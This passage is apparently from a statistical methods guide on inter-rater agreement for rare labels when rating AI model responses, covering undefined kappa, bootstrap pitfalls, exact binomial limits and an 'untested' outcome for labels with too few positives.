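| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A sample can contain some positives and still have too few for a useful estimate. In Jarmak's example, a stream of work has 20 clear defects per 1,000 items. A random sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. At a true rate of 1%, a team needs about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one positive, and about 1,570 for the same chance of seeing at least ten.

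These figures also give the chance of an undefined kappa if the raters never raise false alarms. Less accurate raters will nearly always produce a defined kappa. Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and make their errors independently. When the true rate is 1%, only about one in a thousand samples of 100 outputs will contain no yes from either rater. But most of their yeses will be false alarms, and their kappa over a large sample would be only about 0.16. Kappa is therefore more likely to be undefined with careful raters than with careless ones, unless the careless raters always say no without reading the outputs.

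### Undefined bootstrap draws

Even if kappa can be computed for the full sample, it is undefined in any bootstrap draw that leaves out every yes. Suppose only three of 100 responses got a yes from either rater. A draw of 100 misses all three with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If both raters said yes to the same three, kappa is 1 in every other draw. A team that drops the undefined draws will then report a 95% interval from 1 to 1, based on only three yes responses.

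The problem is worse when the yeses share a prompt. Suppose the 100 responses come from 20 prompts, five per prompt, and all the yeses come from one prompt. Both raters say yes to three of its responses, and only the first rater says yes to a fourth. Kappa is 0.85. When the bootstrap draws whole prompts, 36% of draws leave that prompt out, and kappa is undefined in all of them. In the other draws, kappa hardly varies, because the same prompt supplies all the yeses. After dropping the undefined draws, the team would get an interval from about 0.84 to 0.85.

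If the team drops those draws, the interval describes how much kappa varies across samples that contain a yes, rather than across all the samples the team could have drawn. The dropped draws represent samples from which the team would have learned nothing about positives, so leaving them out makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Besides reporting how many draws were undefined, the team can compute the interval twice, once with all undefined draws set to −1 and once with them all set to 1. If undefined draws make up 0.1% of the total, the limits will barely move. If they make up more than 2.5%, the first calculation gives a lower limit of −1, and the team should say that the data don't establish a lower limit.

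NumPy's `percentile` function returns nan if any draw is undefined, so a programmer may switch to `nanpercentile`, which drops the undefined draws without a warning.

### What to report instead

When either rater used only one label, the results table should report kappa as "not estimable", even if the formula gives zero. The same row should give the four counts, the raw agreement with an exact interval, and the number of positives each rater found.

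An exact interval comes directly from the binomial distribution, so it works even when nobody disagreed. If the true disagreement rate is d, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent responses is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 agreements in 100, the limit is 2.95%, so the raters could still disagree on about 3% of similar responses. For 18 agreements in 18, it is about 15%. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same idea to samples with some disagreements. Anand's 26 agreements in 30 give a two-sided 95% interval of 69% to 96% for the agreement rate.

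The limit assumes that the responses are independent. If the 100 responses came from 20 prompts, a cautious team would also calculate the limit with n = 20, which allows up to 14% disagreement. The team can't estimate a design effect for disagreement from this sample because the raters never disagreed.

A complete report could read: "Kappa could not be estimated because both raters said no to all 100 responses. The one-sided 95% upper limit on disagreement is 3.0%." This supports a claim that each rater would flag at most about 3% of similar responses. A claim about the true rate also needs an assumption about the raters' sensitivity. If they catch only half of the real cases, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

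### Four remedies

The team can get the missing evidence only by drawing more positives. If the first rater labelled a larger collection, the team can sample from the responses that rater marked positive. Otherwise it can use responses from a model that gives in more often, or from prompts that apply more pressure. Jarmak suggests a validation set of 40 routine passes, 40 borderline cases and 40 defects, in which missing one defect changes the detection rate by only 2.5 points. The team then has to reweight the results to describe the whole collection.

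If the collection seems to contain no positives, the team can write some and mix them in. Raters who miss these invented cases probably don't understand the rule. Finding them is weaker evidence that raters do understand it, because invented cases tend to be more obvious than real ones.

Merging categories can help when a label has more than two. A team might plan to combine "mild" and "severe" giving in if either rater uses "severe" fewer than ten times. This rule depends only on how often raters used the category, so the team can't merge categories just to raise kappa. After merging, the team can no longer make claims about severe cases. Merging doesn't help with a yes-or-no label, or with a scale on which every response is rated "none".

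Choosing another coefficient in advance makes the report honest but doesn't make the check informative. When both raters say no to every response, PABAK and AC1 are both exactly 1. If one rater instead says yes to a single response in 100, PABAK is 0.98 and AC1 is 0.99. Scott's pi doesn't help either when one rater gives every item the same label. On Anand's 30 papers, it is −0.07, while kappa is 0.

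Leaving the label untested takes no extra work, and is reasonable for a minor label or when the study claims only that raters flagged very few responses. It isn't enough when the study compares how often two models show the behaviour, because a missed case in one model's responses could change the comparison.

### Passed, failed or untested

If a label with an undefined kappa could pass a gate, two raters who marked every response negative without reading any would pass. A team could also improve its chances of passing by labelling fewer responses. At a true rate of 1%, perfect raters would see no positives in 37% of samples of 100 and in 61% of samples of 50. These are reasons not to pass such a label, even though the raters never disagreed and it seems perverse to reject a label because the model behaved well.

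Counting the label as failed removes that incentive and puts the burden of proof on the researchers, but with 100 responses, perfect raters would fail 37% of the time by chance. Teams also usually revise the labelling rule after a failure, even without evidence that the rule is at fault. A team that keeps revising until some yeses appear may end up with a broader definition than it wanted.

The best choice is a separate outcome, "untested", which blocks the same claims as a failure but leads people to look for more positives instead of writing a new rule. Jarmak treats software releases similarly, in that a breakdown in the test system blocks the release but doesn't count as a fault in it. One of Jarmak's tools has a calibration gate that nobody can run yet because no suitable set of cases exists, and Jarmak counts the gate as unmet.

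A kappa forced to zero can reflect a real failure. If one rater says yes to 60 of 200 responses and the other to none, they clearly understand the rule differently. If the first rater says yes to only one, there is almost no evidence either way. The exact limit helps separate these cases. When one rater says yes to ten responses and the other to none of them, the second rater would probably accept at most 26% of the first rater's yeses in the long run, so the label has failed. With four such responses, the limit is 53%. By that standard, the four papers in Anand's audit are not enough to test the item-count field.

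The plan can therefore set a minimum number of responses that at least one rater has marked yes. Ten is a defensible minimum for a yes-or-no label, since if both raters marked all ten yes, the lower confidence limit on the proportion of shared yeses would be 74%. The minimum should apply even when kappa can be calculated. Otherwise, raters who agreed on all 100 responses but marked only one yes would pass with a kappa of 1. Jarmak's framework for evaluating software migrations similarly requires a minimum number of trials in addition to its thresholds for agreement and kappa, though it has so far run only on replayed test data.

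A team could call a label "untested" and use it anyway, so the registered rule should specify what happens next: "If fewer than ten responses receive a yes from either rater, the label is untested. We will then relabel up to 100 further likely positives. If there are still fewer than ten such responses, we will report the counts and will not compare models on this label."
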